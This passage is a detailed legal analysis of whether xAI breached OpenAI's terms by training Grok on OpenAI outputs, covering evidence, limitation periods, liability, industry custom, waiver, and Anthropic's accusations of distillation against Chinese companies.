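If the account is accurate, a distillation case could be harder to prove from xAI's files. Engineers might have used Signal to discuss which OpenAI model to use and how many answers to collect, and those messages may no longer exist. OpenAI would then have to rely more on its own account records, xAI's training data and code, and witnesses. However, a court can penalise a company that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep, for example by telling jurors they may assume the evidence was unfavourable to the company.

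OpenAI asked the Texas court to order xAI to stop deleting messages and to impose an appropriate remedy. The searches did not turn up the court's response or the current status of the suit.

### The complaint to Congress

OpenAI has been much more outspoken about distillation by Chinese companies. In February 2026, it sent a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of distilling American models. According to the memo, accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had evaded OpenAI's access restrictions, partly by sending requests through third parties that hid the requests' origin. OpenAI described this as free-riding on work that it and other American labs had paid for.

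Less than three months later, Musk admitted under oath that xAI, an American rival, had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI apparently said nothing. Particle.news' *Musk Acknowledges xAI Used OpenAI Outputs to Train Grok in Federal Testimony* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly named Chinese firms over distillation. Anthropic has also cut off xAI's access to Claude's coding tools.

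The companies' locations explain some of the difference. OpenAI would struggle to collect damages from DeepSeek, whose staff and assets are in China, so it makes sense to ask the US government for help. xAI is an American company that OpenAI can sue in California. OpenAI could also present DeepSeek's conduct as a threat to America's lead over China, an argument that doesn't work against xAI.

The evidence also differs. OpenAI described activity it had detected on its own service when it accused DeepSeek, while the public evidence against xAI is Musk's short answer, which gives no account names, dates or amounts. OpenAI may have found xAI's activity in its records and not disclosed it, or it may have found nothing it could trace to xAI.

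Still, these differences better explain why OpenAI didn't complain to Congress about xAI than why it stayed silent. The competing-models clause applies to Chinese and American customers alike. If DeepSeek is free-riding when it distills OpenAI's models, OpenAI would need a reason other than nationality, such as the amount or method of distillation, to treat xAI's distillation as acceptable.

### Why OpenAI might hold back

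OpenAI has not publicly explained its inaction. All the reasons below are inferences from its legal position and its conduct in the other cases.

**OpenAI may lack evidence.** It criticised xAI for making allegations "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but cannot yet show. OpenAI would look foolish if it then sued xAI with little more than one word of testimony. Lin's refusal to give xAI more time also suggests that OpenAI should investigate before suing, and tracing old prompts through contractors or personal accounts could take months.

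OpenAI probably doesn't need to sue right away, but it could lose by waiting too long, as Musk did in his own case. California generally allows four years to sue for breach of a written contract, so a claim over a breach in late 2023 would normally expire in late 2027.

**Losing a lawsuit could weaken the ban against other developers.** OpenAI's ban deters customers partly because they don't know whether a court would enforce it. If OpenAI sued xAI and a judge held that copyright law overrides the ban, every other developer could cite the decision. OpenAI might rather leave the clause untested than risk it against a defendant that can afford excellent lawyers.

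**If OpenAI sued, xAI could request relevant documents from it.** xAI would probably ask whether OpenAI had trained on its competitors' outputs, hoping to show that OpenAI treats the practice as normal. It might also ask how much the distillation cost OpenAI, which could require OpenAI to disclose sensitive details of its prices, costs and customers. A judge could limit these requests and keep some documents confidential, but OpenAI would not control those decisions.

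**Suing could undercut OpenAI's account of Musk.** OpenAI has told several courts that Musk uses litigation to harass a competitor. If it filed a new case against xAI, Musk could accuse OpenAI of the same thing, which would be especially awkward while OpenAI is asking Lin to find that xAI sued in bad faith.

That concern has not made OpenAI avoid litigation with other large companies. Apple sued it over trade secrets in July 2026. In October, OpenAI told the court that a former OpenAI employee had taken confidential files to Apple, and asked for time to investigate and perhaps bring counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Apple had sued first in that case, and OpenAI could identify a specific person and specific files, which it may not be able to do in a case about Grok.

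**OpenAI may benefit more from holding the claim than from filing it.** OpenAI and Musk's companies still have disputes to resolve, including xAI's appeal. If they negotiate a settlement covering every dispute, OpenAI could offer to give up its distillation claim in exchange for something it wants more. It would not have to prove the claim first, as long as xAI took the threat of a lawsuit seriously.

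The risks of a bad precedent and intrusive document requests seem to be the strongest reasons not to sue, because they would remain even if OpenAI had excellent evidence. They aren't reasons to avoid quieter steps, such as closing accounts or sending a letter, which OpenAI may have already taken. OpenAI also hasn't given up its rights merely by waiting, since under its consumer terms, failing to enforce a provision does not waive the right to enforce it later.

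## Does the testimony prove that xAI broke a contract?

Musk's testimony does not prove that xAI broke a contract. It is good evidence that xAI trained Grok partly on OpenAI's outputs, but OpenAI would also have to prove that its terms bound xAI and that the training harmed OpenAI. The biggest gap in the evidence is whether the terms bound xAI, because a developer can obtain ChatGPT's answers without accepting OpenAI's terms.

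### What OpenAI would have to prove

Under California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 303. Breach of Contract* (2025), a plaintiff must prove that the two sides entered into a contract, that the plaintiff did what the contract required or had an excuse, that the defendant broke the contract, and that the breach harmed the plaintiff. OpenAI would have to show that each element is more likely true than not. OpenAI's terms send most claims for money to a private arbitrator, who would apply the same California law.

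Musk's answer of "partly" doesn't help OpenAI prove that xAI broke a contract. In the reported answers, he did not mention an account or say that anyone at xAI had agreed to anything.

**Performance.** OpenAI should be able to prove this element easily. Its main duty was to provide the service, and it evidently did so if a customer received enough answers to train a model. The OpenAI Services Agreement of 2025 also requires both sides to try to settle a dispute informally for up to 60 days before either starts arbitration. The 2023 terms required this only of the customer.

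The testimony is most useful for proving **breach**. Musk was answering a question about distillation, and training Grok on OpenAI's outputs counts as using them to develop a competing model. His answer of "partly" is no defence, since a developer breaks the clause whether OpenAI's outputs make up a tenth of its training data or all of it.

**Harm.** Under the matching verdict form, *CACI No. VF-300. Breach of Contract* (2004), jurors decide whether the breach harmed the plaintiff before they consider damages. If they answer no, the plaintiff loses. How much "partly" covers matters a great deal here. If xAI used a few thousand answers to teach an early Grok how to format its replies, OpenAI may struggle to name a customer it lost as a result. If xAI used millions of worked programming solutions, and a software company then moved its business from OpenAI to xAI, OpenAI could point to a loss,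 but it would still have to show that the customer moved because of what Grok had learned from OpenAI's models rather than because Grok was cheaper.

### Five ways OpenAI's outputs could have reached Grok

Whether xAI had a contract with OpenAI depends mostly on how it got the answers.

OpenAI's case would be simplest if xAI used **its own API account**. Under OpenAI's business terms of August 2023, a customer accepted the terms by signing up, and anyone who signed up on a company's behalf confirmed that they had authority to bind it. Suppose an xAI engineer opened an account that September with a work email address and a company card, and a colleague used it to collect 200,000 answers. The terms made the customer responsible for all activity under its account, so it wouldn't matter which employee collected the answers.

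xAI might argue that the engineer had no power to sign contracts for it. That argument is weak if xAI paid the bills and kept the answers, because a company that knowingly takes the benefit of an agreement usually accepts its obligations too.

The account could also have belonged to another of Musk's companies. The Services Agreement makes a customer liable for what its affiliates do on its account, and it counts companies under common control as affiliates. If xAI's staff used an account held by X Corp., OpenAI would have a straightforward claim against X Corp. To hold xAI liable for breach, OpenAI would have to argue that xAI had also accepted the terms, for instance by using the service.

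When an employee uses a personal ChatGPT account, the employee accepts OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's consumer terms require anyone who uses the service on behalf of a company to have authority to accept the terms for it, but an employee who lacks that authority doesn't gain it by accepting them.

OpenAI would therefore rely on agency law, which binds a company to contracts that its employees make for it within their authority. If a manager told ten engineers to collect ChatGPT's answers for Grok and reimbursed their subscriptions, OpenAI could argue that the engineers accepted the terms on xAI's behalf. If one engineer pasted a few answers into a training file without telling anyone, OpenAI might have a contract claim only against that engineer.

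Under the 2026 consumer terms, OpenAI may add an account opened with a work email address to the employer's business account, and the employer's administrator can then see and control it. If OpenAI did this with an xAI employee's account, that would be good evidence that xAI knew about later use of the account, but it wouldn't prove that xAI had agreed to the terms before the transfer.

OpenAI would also have to show that the user saw the terms and agreed to them. Courts usually enforce online terms if the website displays them clearly and the user does something that plainly signals agreement, such as clicking a button beside them. This is easier to show for a registered user than for someone who used ChatGPT without signing in, which OpenAI has allowed since April 2024.

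Many companies resell access to OpenAI's models or build products on them. These intermediaries accept OpenAI's business terms as its customers, but a developer who gets answers through one of them has not necessarily promised OpenAI anything.

The intermediary may repeat OpenAI's ban in its own terms, but then the developer makes its promise to the intermediary. OpenAI could enforce that promise only if the intermediary's contract was meant to give OpenAI that right. A customer who buys OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service likewise accepts Microsoft's terms, so Microsoft may hold the contract claim.

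The result changes if the intermediary was acting for xAI. Suppose xAI hired a data company to collect GPT-4's answers to 50,000 mathematics problems. OpenAI could argue that the company opened its account as xAI's agent. That argument would probably fail if xAI had instead ordered solutions written by human experts and the company secretly used ChatGPT to save money.

**A purchased or open dataset.** Developers have long shared collections of ChatGPT's answers. Taori, Gulrajani, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University, for example, published 52,000 training examples that they had produced with an OpenAI model for *Alpaca* (2023). They restricted their work to non-commercial research, partly because of OpenAI's ban on competing models.

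The people who collect such answers have accepted OpenAI's terms, but someone who only downloads the dataset has not. The dataset's publisher would normally be the one to enforce any restriction in the dataset's own licence.

If the company that downloaded the file also had an OpenAI account, OpenAI might argue that its terms covered the file. This argument depends on the broader wording that OpenAI used in March 2023 and had replaced for business customers by 28 August. The first version of Grok came out that November, so the older wording could cover at most the early part of its development.

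**Text already on the web** is the only one of the five routes that xAI has publicly described. In December 2023, Grok refused to help a user with malware because doing so would violate "OpenAI's use case policy", according to NDTV's *Grok AI References ChatGPT Maker OpenAI In A Reply, Elon Musk Reacts* (2023). ChatGPT's account on X shared a screenshot and wrote, "We have a lot in common." Musk replied that OpenAI had scraped X for its own training data.

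The Hindu quoted a fuller explanation from Igor Babuschkin, an engineer who worked on Grok. He said the web was "full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had accidentally picked some up while training Grok on web data. He called the problem very rare, promised to fix it in future versions and denied that xAI had used any OpenAI code.

If xAI only collected answers that other people had requested and posted online, OpenAI has almost no contract claim, because xAI may not have used an OpenAI account. This explanation is plausible, since by 2023 people had posted many ChatGPT conversations online, including refusals. But a model trained directly on ChatGPT's answers might make the same mistake, so we can't tell from the episode alone whether it was an accident or distillation.

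Babuschkin's account does not contradict Musk's testimony, because xAI may have picked up ChatGPT's answers by accident in 2023 and deliberately distilled OpenAI's models later. xAI could also claim that Musk meant the accident when he said "partly". That would be a strange way to answer a question about distillation, especially as Musk defended the practice as common in the industry. Babuschkin's promise also makes an accident a less convincing explanation for later versions, since xAI knew about the problem by December 2023.

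### Using Musk's words in a new case

OpenAI could very probably use the testimony as evidence against xAI. Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the current hearing and offered to prove that it is true. Musk's answer would meet that definition in a new case, even though he gave it under oath.

However, Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party use its opponent's own statements against it. For a company, these include statements that an employee or agent made about matters within their role while they held it. Musk ran xAI, so the training of its main product was clearly within his role. It doesn't matter that he was testifying about his own claims against OpenAI. California's evidence rules are narrower, but they also cover people whom a company authorises to speak for it, and an arbitrator could apply looser rules than either.

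Being able to use the statement doesn't settle what it proves. A witness's answer in one case doesn't normally bind a company in another, so xAI could still present evidence that Musk was wrong. It could raise several points:

- Musk may not have known the details. The rule does not require him to have seen the training data himself, but a judge may give his answer less weight if he was repeating what engineers had told him.
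- The answer was short and gave no dates or amounts. xAI could insist that OpenAI also present the surrounding questions and answers, so that nobody hears "partly" in isolation.
- Musk also said that companies use other AIs to "validate" their own. xAI could say that its engineers compared Grok's answers with ChatGPT's but did not train on them.

The last point would help xAI most, because testing a model may not count as developing it. xAI's own contracts offer some support for this distinction. In the enterprise terms of 12 May 2026, SpaceXSI's predecessor banned customers from using its services to help develop competing products, and separately banned them from benchmarking the services. xAI could argue that AI companies treat testing and development as different activities, and that OpenAI would have banned testing by name if it had wanted to.

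But Musk's "validate" remark doesn't cancel his first answer. TechRound places it later in the testimony, so it looks more like a defence of xAI's conduct than an explanation of what he meant by "partly". The remark also wouldn't help xAI if Grok had been trained on marks given by ChatGPT.

OpenAI could question Musk again before a hearing. If he then said that xAI had only tested Grok against ChatGPT, OpenAI could confront him with his earlier sworn answer. But evidence that doesn't depend on what Musk meant would help OpenAI more.

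### Evidence that could fill the gaps

OpenAI can check its **account and billing records** without xAI's help. Sign-up records could show who accepted which version of the terms. Payment cards and network addresses could connect an account to xAI, and bills could show how many tokens the account bought. If an account sent 300,000 mathematics questions in a week, that would look much more like data collection than like an engineer asking for help with code.

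OpenAI may no longer have the questions and answers themselves. The August 2023 business terms required it to delete a customer's content within 30 days of the contract ending, unless the law required it to keep the content. The Services Agreement lets OpenAI keep content that violates the agreement's restrictions, including the competing-models clause. OpenAI may therefore have better evidence of the actual text from 2025 than from 2023.

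A **training-data manifest** lists the files used to train a model, often with their sources and sizes. A court or arbitrator could order xAI to disclose any relevant manifests. One that listed two million GPT-4 answers in Grok 3's training set would prove far more than Musk's testimony. If those answers appeared only in a folder of test results, the manifest would support xAI's account.

**Staff testimony.** Engineers could explain where a file came from and who approved its use. In a federal lawsuit, OpenAI could also require xAI to choose a witness who would answer for the company on topics OpenAI specified, such as how xAI obtained OpenAI's outputs. That witness would have to prepare by consulting colleagues and records.

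**Statistical tests.** A student model may pick up some of its teacher's habits. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib, Amir and colleagues trained students to summarise, answer questions and follow instructions, then tried to identify each one's teacher from a short list. Grammatical patterns, such as an adjective followed by a noun and then a preposition, were more informative than shared words and phrases, which were unreliable clues.

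*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2025) describes a classifier trained to tell which of five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Grok, had written a response. It was right 97.1% of the time on responses it had not seen before, compared with 20% for random guessing. So the version of Grok tested did not write just like ChatGPT. But this doesn't show that xAI avoided OpenAI's outputs, because a model can learn to solve equations from another model's outputs and pick up its writing style elsewhere.

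A watermark can provide stronger evidence. One kind uses a secret key to mark part of the vocabulary as "green" at each step, and the teacher produces green tokens slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but a student trained on enough of this text starts to produce green tokens more often too.

Suppose a quarter of tokens are green by chance. Then 10,000 tokens from an ordinary model should include about 2,500 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 43. If the suspected student produces 2,700, that is 4.6 standard deviations above the expected number. Assuming that the tokens are independent, an ordinary model would produce at least that many by chance in only about two of every million tests.

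Sander, Fernandez, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They trained a student model on instructions and answers from a watermarked model, then looked for traces of the watermark in the student. With access to the student's weights, they could detect the training even when only 5% of the text was watermarked, with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000.

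OpenAI might be able to get that kind of access to one version of Grok without suing. xAI released Grok 2.5 under a source-available licence in August 2025, according to *Grok (chatbot)*. But the method works only if OpenAI was watermarking its text when xAI collected it, and there is no public sign that it was.

Even a perfect statistical test could show only that Grok learned from ChatGPT's answers, not whether xAI got them through its own account or from someone else's website. The test alone therefore couldn't prove the contract claim, and account records are likely to matter more.

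### How long OpenAI has to sue

Under California law, a plaintiff has four years to sue on a written contract (*Code of Civil Procedure* § 337) and two years to sue on an unwritten one (§ 339). The four-year limit should apply to OpenAI's terms, because a written agreement usually still counts as written when a customer accepts it by clicking a button or using the service. The two-year limit could matter if OpenAI could prove only an unwritten understanding with xAI.

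The first version of Grok reached a select group of users on 4 November 2023, judging by Fortune (2023). Grok 3 followed on 17 February 2025. These dates give the following approximate deadlines:

| Latest date of the breach | Written contract | Unwritten contract |
|---|---|---|
| First Grok release, 4 November 2023 | November 2027 | November 2025 |
| Grok 3 release, 17 February 2025 | February 2029 | February 2027 |
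| Musk's testimony, 30 April 2026 | April 2030 | April 2028 |

The real deadlines may be somewhat earlier, since the period for suing normally starts at the breach and xAI trained each model before releasing it. If xAI used OpenAI's outputs in July 2023, for example, a claim over that use would normally expire in July 2027. Each later use could be a separate breach with its own deadline, so OpenAI could lose its claim over the first Grok and still sue over Grok 3.

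OpenAI may have more time to sue if xAI hid the breach. California courts sometimes start the limitations period only when the plaintiff discovered the breach or reasonably should have, particularly if the defendant acted in secret. OpenAI could argue that it learned of the distillation only when Musk testified. xAI would point to ChatGPT's joke in December 2023 as proof that OpenAI already suspected something. OpenAI could fairly reply that xAI had explained the incident as an accident.

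Under both the 2023 terms and the Services Agreement, informal settlement talks can also pause the four-year limit, generally for 60 days. As of December 2026, the limit has not expired even for the first version of Grok, but OpenAI has less than a year left to bring a claim over the earliest possible breaches.

### Which company would be liable?

The company that accepted OpenAI's terms would be the natural defendant, but xAI merged with X in 2025 and became part of SpaceX in 2026. xAI's enterprise terms still named X.AI LLC as the contracting company in May 2026, but SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC had replaced it by October.

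The company that had the OpenAI account would remain liable for any breach even if it changed its name or SpaceX bought its shares. If it merged into another company, the surviving company would normally inherit its liabilities.

If X.AI LLC instead sold Grok's code and data to a new company, the buyer would not automatically take on X.AI's liabilities. Courts make exceptions, for instance when the buyer agreed to take on the liabilities, when the buyer is really the same business under a new name, or when the seller made the transfer to escape its creditors. The change in xAI's terms doesn't show whether X.AI LLC was renamed or transferred its business.

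OpenAI's terms give it some protection because the August 2023 business terms and the Services Agreement both bind a customer's successors. The March 2023 terms barred customers from transferring their obligations at all, even when their ownership changed, so xAI could not have escaped a claim by assigning the contract to another company.

SpaceX would not be liable merely because it owns xAI. OpenAI would need further grounds, such as evidence that SpaceX took part in the distillation or agreed to take on xAI's debts. Until OpenAI knew which company had held the account and which now controlled Grok, it could name several defendants. Two publishers and a group of authors seem to have done this in their copyright suits over Grok's training, since Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* describes the defendants as "the companies behind" the model.

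## Do all AI companies distil each other, and would that excuse xAI?

Distillation is common, but there is no good evidence that all AI companies distil their rivals' models, and it would not excuse xAI if they did. Musk's remark that AI companies "generally" do this is still xAI's most obvious public defence. Its lawyers could try to use it as a legal defence too, by arguing that OpenAI's ban conflicts with industry practice or that OpenAI has given up enforcing it.

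### Which kinds of distillation are common?

Musk's claim is true of companies that distil their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and cites this practice as an example. Some developers also let outsiders distil their models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that permits this, so an American company that trained on R1's answers would not have broken any promise to DeepSeek.

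Neither practice helps xAI, which would need to show that companies commonly train on a rival's outputs against the rival's terms. Few companies admit to that. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that own the teacher models, from unnamed employees, or from a model's odd answers, which suggest where its training data came from.

### Anthropic's accusations against Chinese companies

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. On 23 February 2026, it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it alleged that the companies got access through resellers.

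In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign in a letter to two US senators. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the letter described more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen.

The table combines Anthropic's February figures with those in the June letter. The targets listed with the June figures come from The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. "Agentic" work means planning and carrying out a task in several steps.

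| Company | Alleged exchanges | Skills allegedly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |

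Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts because a single distillation prompt can look harmless. One of its examples asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The Alibaba figures work out at about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so it would be hard to catch the accounts one at a time.

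In some of its alleged prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a scoring guide. Anthropic believes DeepSeek used the grades in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude to "validate" its model, in one sense of Musk's word, and was also training on the results.

Anthropic said it had linked each of the first three campaigns to a company with "high confidence", using network addresses and data attached to the requests. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

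This is stronger evidence than a general complaint about copying, and MiniMax's sudden switch would fit a company gathering training data. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its conclusions. It also reported that one reseller network mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, but did not explain how it separated the two when counting exchanges. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it supports export controls on advanced chips and presented the campaigns as a reason to keep them.

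DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusation, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. The Chinese government gave its first direct reply after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July and a senior White House official accused the company of copying Anthropic's leading model (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier model*, 2026).

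China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, replied that the American accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard. It argued that Chinese companies release their models too soon after the American ones to have relied on distillation. That argument is weak if MiniMax did switch to a new Claude model within a day. The ministry also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none. Even if that is true, those companies may have done nothing wrong, because many Chinese developers publish their models under permissive licences.

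### What is known about American companies?

Apart from Musk's admission about OpenAI, the best-supported American case also involves xAI. In June 2026, The Information's *How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It* reported that xAI had long tried to use Anthropic's technology to develop its own products, even after Anthropic cut off xAI's access. The reporter, Grace Kay, relied on six people involved with the work.

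According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which summarises Kay's report, xAI trained a coding model directly on Claude's outputs for months. After Anthropic withdrew xAI's official access in January 2026, engineers allegedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary. Neither The Decoder nor WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* mentions any response from xAI.

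The report cites six people with direct knowledge, which is good sourcing for a press report, although readers can't judge their motives or see any documents they may have had. It is also more specific than Musk's testimony. It identifies the type of model and the rough period, and suggests that engineers carried on when they had every reason to know that Anthropic objected.

OpenAI could not use the report to argue that xAI must have broken OpenAI's terms because it broke Anthropic's, since courts generally don't allow that kind of inference. But the federal rules of evidence let a party use other acts to show knowledge or the absence of a mistake. If xAI claimed that ChatGPT's answers had reached Grok only by accident, OpenAI might be allowed to show that xAI had deliberately collected another rival's outputs. OpenAI would need testimony or documents to show this, because the report itself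 is hearsay.

The January cut-off is better documented than the alleged training, but it doesn't show that xAI trained a model on Claude's output. xAI's engineers had been using Claude through Cursor, a coding tool, until it stopped working. According to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding*, xAI cofounder Tony Wu told them in an email that productivity would suffer but that the company would be pushed to develop its own coding models. The email shows that xAI relied on Claude to write code, which engineers can do without training a model on that code.

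Anthropic had similarly withdrawn OpenAI's API access in 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race*. WIRED reported at the time that OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models, a practice OpenAI called standard in the industry. Anthropic objected to OpenAI's engineers using its coding tools, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. So both companies considered it normal to test a rival's model, but neither said the same about training on its outputs.

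In March 2023, Google denied a press report that it had trained its chatbot Bard on ChatGPT conversations users had posted online, according to The Verge. Even if the report was right, Google might not have broken OpenAI's terms, because it could have collected the conversations without an OpenAI account.

Strange answers from a model are much weaker evidence of distillation. In 2026, some users claimed that Anthropic had distilled Qwen because Claude misidentified itself when asked in Chinese. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* suggests that Claude probably picked up the answer from messy training data. Some users may also have been talking to Qwen without knowing it, because a reseller can advertise Claude but send requests to a cheaper model. Grok's 2023 reference to OpenAI's policy is similarly weak evidence.

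Musk therefore has some support for saying that xAI is not alone, but not for saying that "generally all" AI companies distil each other. The Chinese cases rest largely on accusations by American competitors, and the two strongest American cases are both about xAI.

### Is it hypocritical to complain?

After Anthropic's February accusation, many people pointed out that AI companies had themselves trained on other people's work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes scepticism online and among industry watchers. In September 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. It was also fighting a case over scraping Reddit.

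Musk made the same criticism. According to Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*, he accused Anthropic of stealing from human programmers what the Chinese companies were now taking from it. If The Information's sources are right, xAI had itself been training on Claude's outputs not long before.

The charge of hypocrisy against OpenAI has some force. Like other developers, it trained its models on vast amounts of writing without the authors' consent, and it defends this as fair use, an exception in US copyright law. It is reasonable to ask why novelists should have to accept AI companies training on their books when OpenAI doesn't accept competitors training on its models' outputs.

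OpenAI can reply that its customers accepted a contract, while most novelists had no contract with OpenAI. This distinction is legally sound but doesn't fully answer the moral objection. OpenAI can set conditions because it controls access to its models, but a novelist whose book is already in circulation has no similar way to make an AI company agree to conditions. The distinction is also less convincing when an AI company scrapes a website whose terms forbid it, as Reddit alleges Anthropic did.

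Critics of distillation, including Anthropic, mostly argue that it lets competitors avoid the cost of research. An article in Just Security argues that Chinese companies' apparent efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". If competitors quickly copy every advance, companies have less reason to pay for the next one.

The strength of this argument depends on how much a student model gains. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has argued that the public evidence points to small effects. Anthropic's figure of 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek gives him some support. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek would have collected 150 million tokens, about 0.001% of the 14.8 trillion it used to train its V3 model.

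But that comparison may understate distillation's importance, because fine-tuning needs far less data than the first stage of training. Stanford researchers used only 52,000 examples to build Alpaca, and DeepSeek used about 800,000 to distil R1 into smaller models. By that standard, DeepSeek's alleged collection from Claude is modest and MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are a lot, even if a coding agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task.

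Distillation may also do limited commercial harm to the company whose model is copied. Fortune (2026) suggested that if Alibaba did copy Claude, this could prove Claude's value as the original. A distiller needs a better model to learn from, so customers who want the best model may still pay for the original. This argument is weaker if most customers would accept a model almost as good for half the price.

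Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, such as those meant to stop people from developing biological weapons. It published no test results to support this. The concern is plausible, because a developer can keep the teacher's helpful answers and discard its refusals. But a student model can learn refusals too, as Grok seems to have done in 2023. The finished model's safety depends largely on the safeguards its own developer adds.

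None of these arguments settles whether xAI broke its contract. A customer that promised not to train a competing model on Output is still bound by that promise, even if OpenAI has treated novelists badly. OpenAI's own conduct may matter, though, if the company asks a court for an injunction.

### Would industry custom excuse xAI?

Industry custom would not ordinarily excuse xAI, because OpenAI's terms expressly forbid using its outputs to build competing models. Under section 1655 of the California Civil Code, courts can read customary terms into a contract only where the contract shows no contrary intention.

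When a contract leaves a question open, a court may look at what is usual in the trade, but usual practice doesn't override what the contract says. For example, if a timber contract makes the builder responsible for unloading, it doesn't matter that merchants usually do it. OpenAI's clause also settles the question, at least for a general chatbot trained on Output, so xAI couldn't rely on industry practice to excuse a breach.

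xAI would also struggle to prove that the custom exists. A trade custom has to be regular enough for both sides to expect it to apply to their agreement. A company that hides behind false accounts evidently doesn't expect the other side to approve. If half the tenants in a building secretly sublet their flats, that doesn't create a custom that overrides the ban in their leases.

The practices AI companies follow openly are worse for xAI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that AI labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commonly keep rival labs from using their models. xAI's own consumer terms banned distillation on the day Musk testified. If there is an industry custom, it seems to include forbidding the practice Musk called standard.

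Industry custom might help xAI argue for a narrower meaning of "develop". California's Code of Civil Procedure allows evidence of trade usage to explain the terms of a written contract, and OpenAI itself has described testing rivals' models as standard. xAI could argue that OpenAI can't have meant to forbid benchmarking, but that argument would not excuse training on OpenAI's models' answers.

### Could OpenAI have waived the ban?

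Waiver means deliberately giving up a right. Under California's standard jury instruction on waiver, CACI No. 336, xAI would have to prove that OpenAI knew xAI was bound by the clause and freely gave up its right to enforce it. xAI would have to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than OpenAI would have to meet to prove a breach.

OpenAI's silence since April is unlikely to count as a waiver, because its consumer terms include a clause against waiver. Courts generally enforce such clauses, though they sometimes find that a party has waived the clause itself by acting as if it did not apply.

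xAI's argument would be much stronger if OpenAI had knowingly helped. Imagine that in March 2025, OpenAI's staff noticed an xAI account sending 300,000 mathematics problems a week and learned that the answers were going into Grok. Instead of objecting, they raised the account's limits and kept sending bills for a year. xAI could plausibly argue that OpenAI had chosen the revenue over its right to complain.

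A related defence, estoppel, would apply if OpenAI had led xAI to believe it would not enforce the ban and xAI had reasonably relied on this. For example, an OpenAI account manager might have told xAI in writing that it could train on the answers, and xAI might then have spent millions of dollars doing so. There is no public sign that anything like this happened. Even if it did, OpenAI could normally withdraw its permission for future training with reasonable notice.

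Selective enforcement is a weaker defence. OpenAI would keep its rights against xAI even if it ignored distillation by other companies, because each customer has its own contract. A long record of ignoring known violations might help xAI argue that OpenAI never intended to enforce the clause. But that would be difficult to argue, because OpenAI publicly complained to Congress about DeepSeek's distillation before Musk testified.

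AI companies seem to consider their business interests when they decide whom to cut off. According to Wu's email, quoted by Storyboard18, Anthropic's January restrictions reflected a policy towards all its major competitors. Yet Anthropic later rented computing capacity from SpaceX, xAI's owner. When OpenAI withdrew its models from Cursor, which by then was working closely with SpaceX on Grok, Anthropic kept Claude available there. The market research firm IDC (2026) suggested the value of SpaceX's computing power might explain this.

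A company can generally decide which customers to serve and which breaches to pursue, though such choices may look inconsistent. Anthropic could overlook one violation to protect a valuable supply of computing power and still sue over another. OpenAI can do the same, so xAI would need evidence of how OpenAI treated xAI's own account, such as an email approving the training.

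## Could a court refuse to enforce the clause?

A court could refuse to enforce the competing-models clause, but it would probably enforce it against a company that accepted OpenAI's terms and then trained a rival chatbot on OpenAI's outputs. xAI's best defence is that the clause conflicts with federal copyright law. A federal judge in California accepted a similar defence in 2024, and the Ninth Circuit does not seem to have ruled on it. xAI could also argue that the clause is an unreasonable restraint of trade under California law, but it would need a lot of evidence about the AI market. Its defences based on antitrust law, misuse and unclean hands are weaker.

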